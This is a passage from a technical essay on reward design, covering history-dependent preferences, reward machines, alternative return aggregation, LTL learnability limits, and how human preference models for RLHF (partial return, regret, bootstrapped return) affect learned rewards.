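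Modal tasks are less closely related to endings than the other two classes. If an agent copies the report elsewhere and then wipes the disk, the person may care mainly about whether someone can restore the copy. That depends on what is possible after the wipe, and the order of past events matters only because it affects those possibilities.

Another difficulty arises when an agent serves people, or goals, with different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates it with someone who chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted returns gives these values:

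| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But a person who repeats the calculation every day gets the same answer each time, so they play forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. The theorem assumes that each objective and the combined preference meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and that plans don't change just because time has passed. It also assumes that if two options are equally good under every objective, they are equally good under the combined preference. Together with some technical conditions, these assumptions rule out a combination that ignores history whenever the discount factors can differ.

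This failure differs from the one in the disk example. The value of each day's work or play doesn't depend on what happens on other days, so these preferences pass the four-trajectory test. The best choice changes from play to work because play is discounted faster. On the first day play contributes 0.5 and work 0.3, but on the second day play contributes 0.25 and work 0.27. Pitis says that the best policy must remember that the person has already played, but here counting the days would be enough. Counting steps wouldn't help in the disk example, where the agent can reach the second step with or without a report.

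### Is it irrational for the past to matter?

One response to these results is that a rational goal should meet the extra condition, and that people who break it are making a mistake. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the extensive research by Kahneman, Tversky and others on how people depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, but they distinguish expressing a goal from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. Their theorem concerns goals that someone can express rationally. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* similarly accepts that discounted sums have little empirical support as a description of people, but denies that this undermines them as a standard for rational choice.

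This answer works well for some of the human evidence, such as the cold-water choices, which rested largely on mistaken memories. But it doesn't apply to the disk example, where the person's preferences meet all four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The person remembers everything correctly and is consistent about risk. They think wiping a disk is worse when it holds something valuable.

The usual complaint about preferences that change over time is that they lead people to abandon their own plans. Bowling and colleagues give the example of someone who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but who takes the $100 when the hundredth day comes. They show that the independence condition is enough to prevent this kind of reversal, so the complaint doesn't show that rationality also requires memorylessness. Under independence, someone who prefers one continuation when a history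 is only a possibility must still prefer it once that history has happened.

The person in the disk example meets this requirement. Before the agent starts, they want it to leave the disk alone if it writes the report and to wipe the disk if it idles. They still want this after the first step. Their preference depends on what has happened, but they never want to change the plan.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue for memorylessness by saying that a state which is enough to predict the future should also be enough to compare possible futures. But a state can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, a state that records only which command is running may be enough to predict which commands can run next, but it doesn't record what a wipe would destroy.

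*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* is more cautious about its assumption that preferences don't depend on history. It offers several possible justifications. One is that typical reinforcement learning agents work this way. Another is that a designer can make the assumption true by building an internal state that separates histories whenever they lead to different preferences. These are good reasons to design agents this way, but they don't make the disk preferences irrational.

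Pitis raises the more serious objection that preferences over trajectories may be the wrong place to start. People who judge the agent's decisions as well as the outcome often think about what else could have happened, so their preferences may not meet even the independence condition. This is a problem for judgements of recorded behaviour, but it matters less in the disk example, which involves no chance and where the values concern only what the person ends up with.

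The disk preferences are therefore a reasonable goal that this reward can't express, and changing the goal just to fit the reward would be a mistake. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that when a goal depends on history in this way, the designer should consider adding more information about the past to the state.

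## Can memory, or a rule other than summing, represent the preference?

In principle, rewards that depend on the past can always represent the preference. Any utility u over finite histories can be written as an undiscounted sum in which the reward at each step is the change in u at that step. Bowling and colleagues note that the reward hypothesis then holds trivially.

It is trivial because this recipe puts no limits on u. Suppose u is 1 for trajectories in which the agent has turned left a prime number of times, and 0 for all others. The second left turn then earns 1, the third 0, the fourth −1 and the fifth 1, and the rewards always add up to u. We therefore learn almost nothing about a preference from knowing that such a sum exists.

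How much of the history the reward needs depends on the preference. Two histories can share the same memory state if every continuation changes the utility by the same amount after either one. One bit is enough for the disk example, but the left turns require a count that can grow without limit.

### A running score

A single number is enough to represent many cases of nullification and reversal. Let c be a running score that starts at 0. Each event has a reward r and a multiplier m, and it updates the score to

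new c = m × c + r.

The agent receives the change in c. A multiplier of 1 preserves earlier credit, 0 nullifies it and −1 reverses it. The disk example needs these settings:

| Event | m | r | Change in c after writing | Change in c after idling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the disk alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wipe the disk | 0 | 1 | −9 | +1 |

Writing the report has a multiplier of 1 and a reward of 10, and idling has a multiplier of 1 and a reward of 0. The totals are therefore 10, 1, 0 and 1, as required.

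The running score also fixes the problem with a fixed penalty for wiping, which was too large for a disk of notes worth 2 and too small for a disk with three reports worth 10 each. The reward for wiping is now 1 − 2 = −1 in the first case and 1 − 30 = −29 in the second, so the final score is 1 in both cases.

The friend's promise is a case of reversal. Suppose the promise is worth 2. Turning up to help multiplies the score so far by 1 and adds 8, while staying away multiplies it by −2 and subtracts 5. If he turns up, the final score is 10 with the promise and 8 without it. If he stays away, it is −2 × 2 − 5 = −9 with the promise and −5 without it. The promise therefore adds 2 when he keeps it and subtracts 4 when he breaks it.

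After three events, the score is

c = r₃ + m₃r₂ + m₃m₂r₁.

In the running score, an event scales only the rewards before it, whereas with the varying discounts of the Markov Reward Theorem, where the total was r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃, an event could scale only the rewards after it. Suppose the kindness is worth 5 and the betrayal is worth −3 and has a multiplier of 0.2. The running score is 0.2 × 5 − 3 = −2 if the kindness comes first and −3 + 5 = 2 if the betrayal comes first. The varying discount gave 2 when the kindness came first and −2 when the betrayal did.

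One score isn't enough if the agent does several unrelated things. If the agent sent a useful email before wiping the disk, a multiplier of 0 would remove the credit for the email too. The designer needs one score for the disk and another for everything else. The number of scores depends on how many things the agent can undo separately, and doesn't grow with the length of the trajectory.

### Late payments under discounting

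The running score works unchanged only when γ = 1. If γ is below 1, the designer must divide a reward given at step t by γ^t, as with the final potential. With γ = 0.99, cancelling one unit of reward received at step 0 takes a reward of about −20 at step 300, or about −23,000 at step 1,000.

The penalty needed to cancel the credit grows by about 1% per step until the agent either cancels the credit or reaches the end. Discounted to the start, each penalty is worth exactly −1, so the return is correct. But the agent has to learn from rewards of very different sizes. If only one attempt in a thousand includes a wipe at step 1,000, the estimated value of the states just before it will depend heavily on whether the agent has yet seen the penalty of 23,000. Setting γ = 1 avoids this problem if every trajectory ends within a reasonable time.

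### Reward machines

Memory can also take the form of a finite set of states. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a reward function that moves from one memory state to another when it detects certain events. Each memory state has its own rule for assigning rewards.

Their main example is an agent that must deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one memory state and moves to another when the agent picks up the coffee. Reaching the office then earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration at any point ends the task with no reward. The agent can stand in the office doorway with or without coffee, and a reward based only on its position would be the same in both cases.

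If the agent's state includes the memory state, the reward is Markov again. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that any policy has the same expected discounted return in this enlarged problem as in the original one, so ordinary learning methods apply. But the state space is larger. With 100 positions and two memory states, the agent may have to learn what to do in 200 situations.

The agent also has to wait for its reward, because picking up the coffee earns nothing by itself. Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce this difficulty by showing the agent the machine, so that it can break the task into stages, receive shaping rewards for progress between memory states, and work out what a step would have earned in a different memory state. In their experiments, agents learned faster and ended up with better policies.

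A reward machine can represent any reward that depends only on which of a finite number of patterns, called *regular expressions*, the history matches. It can't keep an unlimited count, such as how often the agent has visited a state. If the agent can write any number of reports worth 10 each, the running score has no upper limit, so no reward machine can store it. If the disk holds at most 20 reports, 21 memory states are enough.

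### Writing the rule as a formula

Memory states are hard to write by hand when the rules are complicated. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove showed how to derive them automatically from formulas in a *temporal logic*, a language for statements about when things are true. Their formulas refer only to the past, using terms such as "previously", "at some point" and "since". The agent receives a formula's reward at every step where the formula is true.

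Three formulas are enough for the disk example:

- the agent is writing the report: 10;
- the agent is wiping the disk: 1;
- the agent is wiping the disk, and has written a report since any earlier wipe: −10.

Writing and then wiping gives 10 + 1 − 10 = 1, while idling and then wiping gives 1.

The method works out what must have been true one step earlier for each formula to be true now, then repeats this for the step before that. These conditions become labels on the state. For example, suppose a reward depends on Q being true now and P having been true two steps ago. If P and Q are the only facts that describe the environment, there are four ordinary states. Bacchus and colleagues show that the enlarged problem needs 12, because the labels must also record at which recent steps P was true.

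The number of labels per state is at most 2^L, where L is the total length of the formulas. Some rules do need exponential growth. To know at every step whether P was true exactly n steps ago, the agent must remember P's value at each of the last n steps, which gives 2^n possibilities, or about a million for n = 20. But knowing whether P was ever true takes only one bit. A preference that penalizes a betrayal forever can therefore need less memory than one that stops penalizing it after exactly 20 steps.

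### An agent that cannot see the memory

Even if a designer can compute the right reward, the agent may not have the information it needs to choose the right action. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should make coffee only when someone has asked for it. If the robot's state doesn't record the request, the robot may learn to make coffee all the time or never, depending on how common requests are and how much the coffee costs. Adding one state variable that records whether an order is still unserved solves the problem.

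The same thing can happen with the disk if someone else may have saved a report there and the agent can't check. If a report is present with probability p, wiping the disk has an expected reward of −9p + (1 − p) = 1 − 10p, and leaving it alone has a reward of 0. The agent should always wipe the disk if p is below 10% and never if p is above 10%. If p is 5%, it will destroy a report in one of every 20 wipes on average, although the reward correctly represents what the person wants.

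The designer, too, may be unable to provide a reward based on the full history. The running score, reward machines and temporal formulas help only when a summary of the past is enough.

### Scoring by the worst moment or by peak and end

So far, events have determined how earlier rewards count. Another approach keeps ordinary rewards for each moment but combines them by a rule other than summing. For example, a designer might care about the lowest reward in a trajectory, or about the average.

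*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) shows how to turn problems that combine rewards by another rule into ordinary ones that sum them. The new reward at each step is the change in the combined score, and the state gains just enough memory to compute it. If the score is the minimum of the rewards, the memory is the lowest reward so far. For original rewards of 3, 5 and 1, the agent receives 3, then 0 because the minimum hasn't changed, then −2 because it has fallen to 1. The new rewards add up to 1, the minimum of the original ones.

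Computing an average requires remembering two numbers, the total and the count. The *Sharpe ratio*, which investors use to judge returns against risk, requires three, because it divides the average return by the standard deviation of the returns. Some memory works for any rule, because the state can store every past reward, but the method is most useful when the memory stays the same size as the trajectory gets longer.

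The peak-end rule requires remembering only two numbers, the worst discomfort so far and the latest. People in Varey and Kahneman's study judged the discomfort ratings 2-5-8-4 less unpleasant than 2-5-8. Suppose the score starts at 0 and is then minus the average of the worst and latest ratings, and each reward is the change in score. For 2-5-8-4, the scores are −2, −5, −8 and −6, so the rewards are −2, −3, −3 and +2. They sum to −6, compared with −8 without the final 4, which matches people's judgement but also gives an agent maximising the sum an incentive to add milder pain at the end.

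Nägele and colleagues give a small example of why the memory matters when chance is involved. The agent first receives 1 or −1 with equal probability. It then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Its goal is to maximize the expected minimum of the two rewards.

| First reward | Expected minimum if it takes the 0 | Expected minimum if it gambles |
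|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |

The agent should gamble after a 1 and play safe after a −1, which averages −0.15. An earlier method without memory always plays safe and averages −0.5. The best policy that ignores the first reward is to always gamble, which averages −0.2.

They also tested their method on larger problems. In a simulated moon landing, they penalised an agent for its highest speed during the flight. This agent balanced a low top speed with the other goals of landing better than an agent penalised for the sum of its squared speeds.

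In another set of tasks, the score was the best result reached at any point in the trajectory. When simplifying diagrams of quantum processes, ordinary training took about twice as many steps as the new method to reach the best performance. On five tasks of preparing quantum states, the new method's average performance over training was between 3% and 62% higher. On five tasks of finding error-correcting codes, it made almost no difference.

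Using the best result so far makes sense in a search, where the program can save a good candidate and keep looking. It would be wrong for the disk, because the agent would keep full credit for a report that it later deleted. Nägele and colleagues also found that training with this rule started slowly when trajectories had many hundreds of steps, possibly because the agent received no reward until it beat its previous best.

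Their investment experiment was less successful. They trained agents to divide money among 11 stock-market sectors, using data from 2006 to 2021. Training on the exact Sharpe ratio gave an average ratio of 13.33 on the training years, compared with 10.51 for a common approximation. This advantage disappeared on later test years, when the averages were 0.51 and 0.53.

### Working backwards from the ending

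Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, leave both the rewards and the state unchanged, and change how the agent calculates the value of what lies ahead. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the *Bellman equation*, which for a known next state is

value now = reward + γ × value of the next state.

Tang and colleagues replace the addition with another rule, such as a minimum or an average. For a minimum, the value at each step is the lower of the current reward and the smallest later reward. If the rewards are 3, 5 and 1, the calculation starts from the last reward and gives 1 at every step. For an average, the calculation also works backward, but it keeps a count of the rewards and their total. With the same rewards, the count and total go from (1, 1) to (2, 6) to (3, 9), which gives an average of 3.

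This avoids storing the past, but it doesn't always let the agent choose correctly. In a deterministic task scored by its minimum, the agent can safely ignore earlier rewards, because raising the lowest future reward never lowers the overall minimum. In the gambling example it can't, because a policy based on the unchanged state makes the same choice after 1 and −1, and so averages at most −0.2. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that chance creates difficulties for their approach and leave a full treatment to later work.

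The disk example is a problem even without chance. We can calculate the running score backwards by carrying two numbers, the reward from the ending and the multiplier the ending applies to the earlier score. Leaving the disk alone gives (0, 1), and wiping it gives (1, 0). If the earlier score is c, the final scores are c and 1, so leaving the disk alone is better when c is 10 and worse when c is 0. Tang and colleagues define the best policy using a fixed ordering of such summaries, but no fixed ordering of these two is right in both cases. The backward calculation can score a complete plan correctly, but an agent choosing an ending still needs to know c.

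Their experiments are better evidence that the rule affects behaviour than that these rules match what people want. In a moon-landing simulation, the usual discounted sum led to smooth landings. Maximising the highest discounted reward led to aggressive flying and more risk of a crash, while maximising the lowest reward led to a cautious descent. When they subtracted the variance of the rewards from the discounted sum, the lander stayed in the air until the mission failed, because successful landings and crashes both produced extreme rewards.

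Tang and colleagues also tried the investment task. Their method had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.12 on test data, compared with 0.48 for Nägele and colleagues' method and 0.29 for the approximation. But they ran each method with only five random seeds, and the standard deviations were 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22. The difference between 1.12 and 0.48 is slightly more than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

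Some rules don't fit either approach well. Tang and colleagues give the example of the median, which can't be calculated exactly from a fixed-size summary updated as rewards arrive. Their approach also leaves the designer to choose the rule, and a choice that looks reasonable can turn out badly, as it did with the lander that didn't land.

### Tasks that never end

If a task has no ending, there may be no final score to maximise. Suppose one agent repeatedly creates and destroys an object, so that its running score alternates between 1 and 0, while another earns 0.5 at the start and keeps it. Bowling and colleagues say that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the histories it has produced are always at least as good as the other's. Neither agent's policy meets this condition, because the lead changes at every step. The designer has to choose another criterion,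 such as the average score over time.

Another option is *linear temporal logic*, or LTL, which can describe goals for endless trajectories, such as "eventually reach the goal", "always stay upright" or "eventually stay upright forever". The agent tries to maximise the probability of meeting the goal, but it may be unable to learn to do this reliably, even when the goal is clear.

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for an LTL goal exactly when some fixed number of steps settles whether the agent has met it. "Stay upright for 100 steps" qualifies, but "eventually reach the goal" and "always stay upright" don't. The guarantee must hold with high probability after a reasonable number of samples. That number may depend on the size of the environment, the permitted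 error and the permitted chance of failure, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

To see why, imagine an agent with two buttons. One opens a door to the goal with a small probability p each time, and the other opens a trapdoor with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. Pressing the right button forever reaches the goal with certainty, and pressing the wrong one never does. Until a door opens, though, the agent can't tell which is which. To guarantee a good policy with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

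log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For a 95% guarantee, this is about 230 if p is 0.01 and about 23,000 if p is 0.0001. Since p could be smaller still, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms, and found that they needed many more samples as p became smaller.

Discounting avoids this problem by giving late success almost no value. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, then with p = 0.0001 even the right button has an expected return of only about 0.01, so an agent allowed an error of 0.1 can press either button. This makes the task easier to learn, but only because the agent no longer has to aim for the ending the designer wanted.

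*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a broader condition under which learning guarantees are possible. Roughly, one must be able to calculate a trajectory's score to any desired accuracy from a long enough initial part. A discounted sum of bounded rewards meets this condition because very late rewards hardly change the total. "Eventually reach the goal" doesn't, because a trajectory that hasn't yet reached the goal could always reach it later.

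Other work obtains guarantees by adding assumptions or weakening the guarantee. An algorithm that Yang and colleagues describe requires the smallest transition probability in the environment as an input, which rules out arbitrarily rare doors. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives guarantees for goals that the agent must achieve repeatedly, but assumes a simulator that can sample any action from any state. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) aims for asymptotic optimality, which means approaching the best policy in the long run, with no bound on how long it takes to reach a good one.

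A deadline is often the simplest solution. The agent can learn the goal "Have the report on the disk at step 1,000" with a guarantee, and a wipe at step 999 still counts in full. The designer has to choose a sensible deadline, because the agent has no reason to keep the report after step 1,000.

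## What are people responding to when they compare clips of behaviour?

A deadline helps designers who already know which ending they want. Designers who have to learn from people which ending is preferred usually show them short clips, and many clips stop before the task is over. Someone who prefers the clip with the better ending may care about that ending for its own sake, or may be guessing what would have happened next. Learning from the choice therefore requires an assumption about how people score clips.

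### Three scores for the same clips

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. Reaching the treasure gives a large reward, and each step gives a reward of −1. Clip A shows one step to the left, away from the treasure, and clip B shows two steps towards it. The partial returns are −1 for A and −2 for B, so anyone who judges by partial return should choose A, but most people would probably choose B.

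For example, suppose the robot moves along a row of seven cells, starting in cell 2. Reaching the treasure in cell 7 gives a reward of 10, and each step gives a reward of −1. Clip A ends in cell 1, six steps from the treasure, and clip B ends in cell 4, three steps away. Let V be the most reward the robot can still collect from a given cell. V is 10 − 5 = 5 at the start, 10 − 6 = 4 at the end of A, and 10 − 3 = 7 at the end of B.

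The *bootstrapped return* adds the value of the final state to the partial return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(final state).

*Regret* measures how far the clip falls short of the best the robot could have done from where it started:

regret = V(first state) − [partial return + V(final state)].

Some papers use *cumulative advantage*, which is regret with the sign reversed.

| Score | Clip A | Clip B | Better clip |
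|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | A |
| Bootstrapped return | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | B |
| Regret (lower is better) | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 5 = 0 | B |

If we put these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula, people should choose B about 27% of the time under partial return and about 88% of the time under the other two. As with the car near the brick wall, a forecast can explain this preference without the peak-end rule or any revaluing of the past.

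The choice also depends on what the person believes. Marklund and Van Roy imagine someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. For this person, clip A ends one step from the treasure and has a bootstrapped return of −1 + 9 = 8, compared with 5 for clip B. This person should therefore choose A, although they want the same thing as everyone else.

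Regret and bootstrapped return rank the clips the same way in this example because both clips start in the same cell. The rankings can differ when the clips start in different cells. Suppose the robot steps the wrong way in one clip, from cell 6 to cell 5, and the right way in another, from cell 1 to cell 2. The first clip has the higher bootstrapped return (7 against 4) because it ends closer to the treasure, but the second has the lower regret (0 against 2) because the robot made no mistake.

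Partial return and regret can also differ because of chance. Good luck lowers regret under the formula above, so Knox and colleagues also define a version that removes this effect by comparing the expected return of each action with that of the best action available. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and has a 0.1% chance of paying 1,000, for an expected loss of 1. A clip in which the ticket wins has a partial return of 998 but a regret of 1, while a clip in which nobody buys a ticket has a regret of 0. Someone who judges the decisions would prefer the second clip, even after seeing the win.

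### Choices in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. It loses 1 for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. Some cells also contain a coin that adds 1 or a roadblock that subtracts 1.

The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They explained the rewards as dollar amounts and let people drive the van. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, choosing one clip or answering "same" or "can't tell". After removing the "can't tell" answers and the people who seemed not to understand the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

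Knox and colleagues tested whether people considered more than the rewards inside a clip by looking at pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by the same amount. Only two such groups, with differences of −1 and −2, had enough varied data. In both groups, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more from the first state to the last (correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001).

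This is good evidence that partial return doesn't fully explain how people compare clips. It doesn't show whether people use regret or bootstrapped return, because the test combined the first and final values into a single change.

Regret also predicted people's choices better than partial return did. Knox and colleagues measured prediction error with cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the choices people actually made. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69, while partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret had a loss of 0.57. A model would get roughly the same loss as partial return if it gave every actual choice a probability of 54%, and roughly the same loss as regret if it gave every actual choice 57%. Regret therefore still left most of the variation in choices unexplained.

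The researchers then learned rewards from the human choices and checked how well a van would drive if it maximised them. With about 180 or more comparisons, the regret and partial return models both always led to near-optimal driving. With between about 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often. Knox and colleagues had chosen some of the pairs to help the partial return model, and without those pairs it led to worse driving than choosing actions at random.

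The experiment has an important limitation as evidence about endings, because the researchers had already decided that the goal was a sum. Participants learned a list of prices and tried to maximise the total. The results show that people look ahead when they pursue such a goal, but they can't show whether people's own goals are sums.

### Changing how people answer

Instead of finding a model that fits people better, a designer can try to make people fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the same delivery game. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

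In the first experiment, people saw either the partial return or the regret of each clip while comparing clips. About 40 people took part in each condition. In both conditions, people's choices became more consistent with the number they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. A designer can't do this in practice, because computing these numbers requires the reward that the designer is trying to learn.

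In a second experiment, they taught people to calculate one of the two scores and choose by it. This also worked for both scores, with 10 people in each condition. But when people learned the method in the delivery game and then judged a different game about a spaceship travelling to Earth, only the partial return training changed their choices significantly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired people out. The regret training also had less room to change choices, since people without this training already followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return.

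The simplest intervention was to change the question. A control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" produced a smaller shift towards regret, which could easily have been due to chance. Each group had only nine people, so a few unusual participants could have changed the results substantially.

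The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the researchers asked some people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider both the rewards in the clip and where the van ended up, even if it got there by luck. The question did not significantly improve the fit of the model based on those two factors, but it did for the version of regret that removes luck.

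In most of these experiments, the interventions led to better learned rewards, but the researchers had given all the participants a goal to pursue. When people judge by their own values, data that fit the model better may not describe those values better. Someone who thinks a betrayal spoils earlier kindness could still answer a question about immediate outcomes, but would have to leave that judgement out. Training people to add up rewards could therefore remove from the data the preference that the designer needs to learn about.

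When people were taught to follow partial return in the delivery game, their choices fitted the partial return model better. Unexpectedly, the rewards learned from those choices led to good driving less often than rewards learned from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in the model that remains even when people follow it exactly.

### What perfect data would reveal

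Suppose people's choices follow a model exactly, and they compare every possible pair of clips of some fixed length as many times as we like. Knox and colleagues call the model *identifiable* if any reward that best fits these choices has the same optimal policies as the true reward. They prove that the regret model is identifiable and the partial return model isn't.

Under the regret model, a clip has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. So the clips people like best are exactly those that contain only optimal actions. These clips identify the optimal actions in every state, and any reward that fits the choices must make the same actions optimal.

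Partial return can fail when people make no errors, because their choices then reveal only the order of the outcomes. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an equal chance of gaining w or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if w is 11 but not if w is 9, yet people who judge by partial return make the same choices between clips in both cases. If w is 11, people who judge by regret would prefer both gambling clips to the safe one, even the clip in which the agent loses 10.

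Comparisons of short clips can fail to show which route is better, even when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can leave a building through an exit with a reward of −10, or take a detour of two steps with equal rewards. If each clip shows a single step, people who make no errors prefer a detour step to the exit whether the step's reward is −1 or −6. They make the same choices in both cases, although the detour's total reward is −2 in the first, which is better than the exit, and −12 in the second, which is worse.

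A more serious problem occurs in tasks that can end at different times. Suppose each step before the goal has a reward of −1, and we add 2 to every reward. In three-step clips, this raises every partial return by 6, so the differences between clips and the choice probabilities stay the same. But each step now has a reward of 1, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Noisy choices don't help us detect the change, because the noise depends on the same differences.

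Finally, if each clip is one step long, the choices contain no information about the discount factor, even though changing the discount factor can change which policy is best.

Identifiability shows which model would be most useful if people followed it, and Knox and colleagues present it that way. The regret model is demanding for people, because they have to recognise optimal behaviour when they see it. It also requires more computation, because the algorithm has to estimate the best possible future under every reward it considers.

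### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most algorithms still assume that people judge clips by partial return, so they learn one number for each step and add these numbers up within a clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what these numbers represent if people actually judge by regret.

The algorithm then learns an approximation of each action's *advantage*, which is its expected return minus that of the best action. In the row with the treasure, a step to the right has an advantage of 0 and a step to the left has an advantage of −2, because the robot loses 1 for the step and another 1 for coming back. The true reward for either step is −1, unless the step reaches the treasure.

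If the algorithm learned the advantages exactly, using them as rewards would do no harm. The best possible return from any state would be 0, and only optimal actions would achieve it, whatever the discount factor. Using the advantages as rewards is equivalent to shaping the true reward with a potential equal to V, and it can speed up learning because the agent finds out immediately whether each action was a mistake.

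In practice the algorithm makes errors, and comparing clips of equal length doesn't determine the overall level of the advantages. Suppose every learned advantage is 1.5 too high. A step to the right then earns 1.5 and a step to the left earns −0.5, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, the robot does better by going back and forth forever than by collecting the treasure. If every advantage is too low, a robot that should patrol a building indefinitely may look for a way to end the task.

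Knox and colleagues found this pattern in simulations where the choices followed regret. They compared two methods, one that treated the learned advantages as rewards and one that took the action with the highest advantage in each state. The methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the highest total for any loop was positive or negative and whether the best policy should end the task.

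Adding steps with a reward of 0 after the end of a task brought the learned advantages closer to the right level but did not fully correct them. Taking the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem, because adding a constant to every advantage doesn't change which is highest.

The same reinterpretation applies to chatbots. Developers often collect comparisons of single replies and train the chatbot as if each reply were a separate task, which amounts to setting γ to 0. This is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward, because a conversation continues after the reply. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the effect on the rest of the conversation, so ignoring later scores does no harm. But this works only to the extent that the people comparing replies thought about what would follow.

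An advantage also depends on the environment people imagine the agent is in. Someone who believes the row wraps around will think that pushing against the left wall is the best move from cell 1. If the algorithm correctly treats the wall as solid and assumes that the person does too, it will infer that the person wants the robot to push against the wall.

### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy's remedy is to learn two functions from the choices, a reward r for each step and a value V for the state in which each clip ends. Mistaken beliefs about the future can then affect V without affecting r. Their *Alignment Theorem* gives conditions under which this works.

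The theorem relates preferences between clips to preferences between lotteries over endless trajectories. Its first assumption is that some reward function r expresses the second kind of preference. If G(ℓ) is the expected discounted return of a lottery ℓ, the person considers ℓ at least as good as ℓ′ exactly when

G(ℓ) − G(ℓ′) has a limit of at least 0 as γ approaches 1.

The second assumption is that the person imagines every clip continuing under one fixed policy for the agent and one fixed set of rules for the environment. Each clip then gives a lottery over endless trajectories that start with it, and the person likes clip h at least as much as clip h′ exactly when they like the lottery for h at least as much as the lottery for h′. The policy they imagine may be a bad one, and the rules may differ from the environment's actual rules.

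The theorem then has two parts. First, there are functions r and V such that the person likes h at least as much as h′ exactly when

partial return of h + V(end of h) ≥ partial return of h′ + V(end of h′).

Second, whenever a pair r and V fits all the clip preferences in this way, r alone represents the person's preferences between endless lotteries. An agent can therefore discard V and pursue r using its own, more accurate knowledge of the environment.

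This is possible because V depends only on where a clip ends. Suppose the robot walks directly from cell 2 to cell 4 in one clip, and takes an extra step back and forth on the way in another. Both clips end in cell 4, so the person's beliefs about the future from there cancel out. The person prefers the direct route only because each step reduces the reward. Once we know by how much, we can learn about V by comparing clips with different endings.

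Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people who wanted the robot to reach the same corner. One of them wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when V varied more between states, and faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state.

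They also worked out what happens when people use one score and the algorithm assumes another. The table shows whether unlimited data would lead to a reward that matches the person's goal.

| How people choose | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes cumulative advantage | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
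| Cumulative advantage, mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in this table because it includes partial return as the special case in which V is always 0. But it can still be wrong if people judge decisions by mistaken standards, which is compatible with Knox and colleagues' results.

The theorem also requires the person to believe that a clip has only a temporary effect on what happens later, so that the long-run share of time spent in each state doesn't depend on where the agent starts. Someone who thinks that one mistake could leave the robot broken forever, while a careful robot would keep working, doesn't meet this condition. Yet irreversible mistakes are among the endings people have most reason to care about.

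### How long should a clip be?

In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) assume that people judge a clip by adding up the discounted rewards for all but its last step, plus a rough estimate of the return from that step onwards. They use this assumption to decide how long clips should be. Their training method adjusts the agent's policy directly from comparisons, without first learning a reward.

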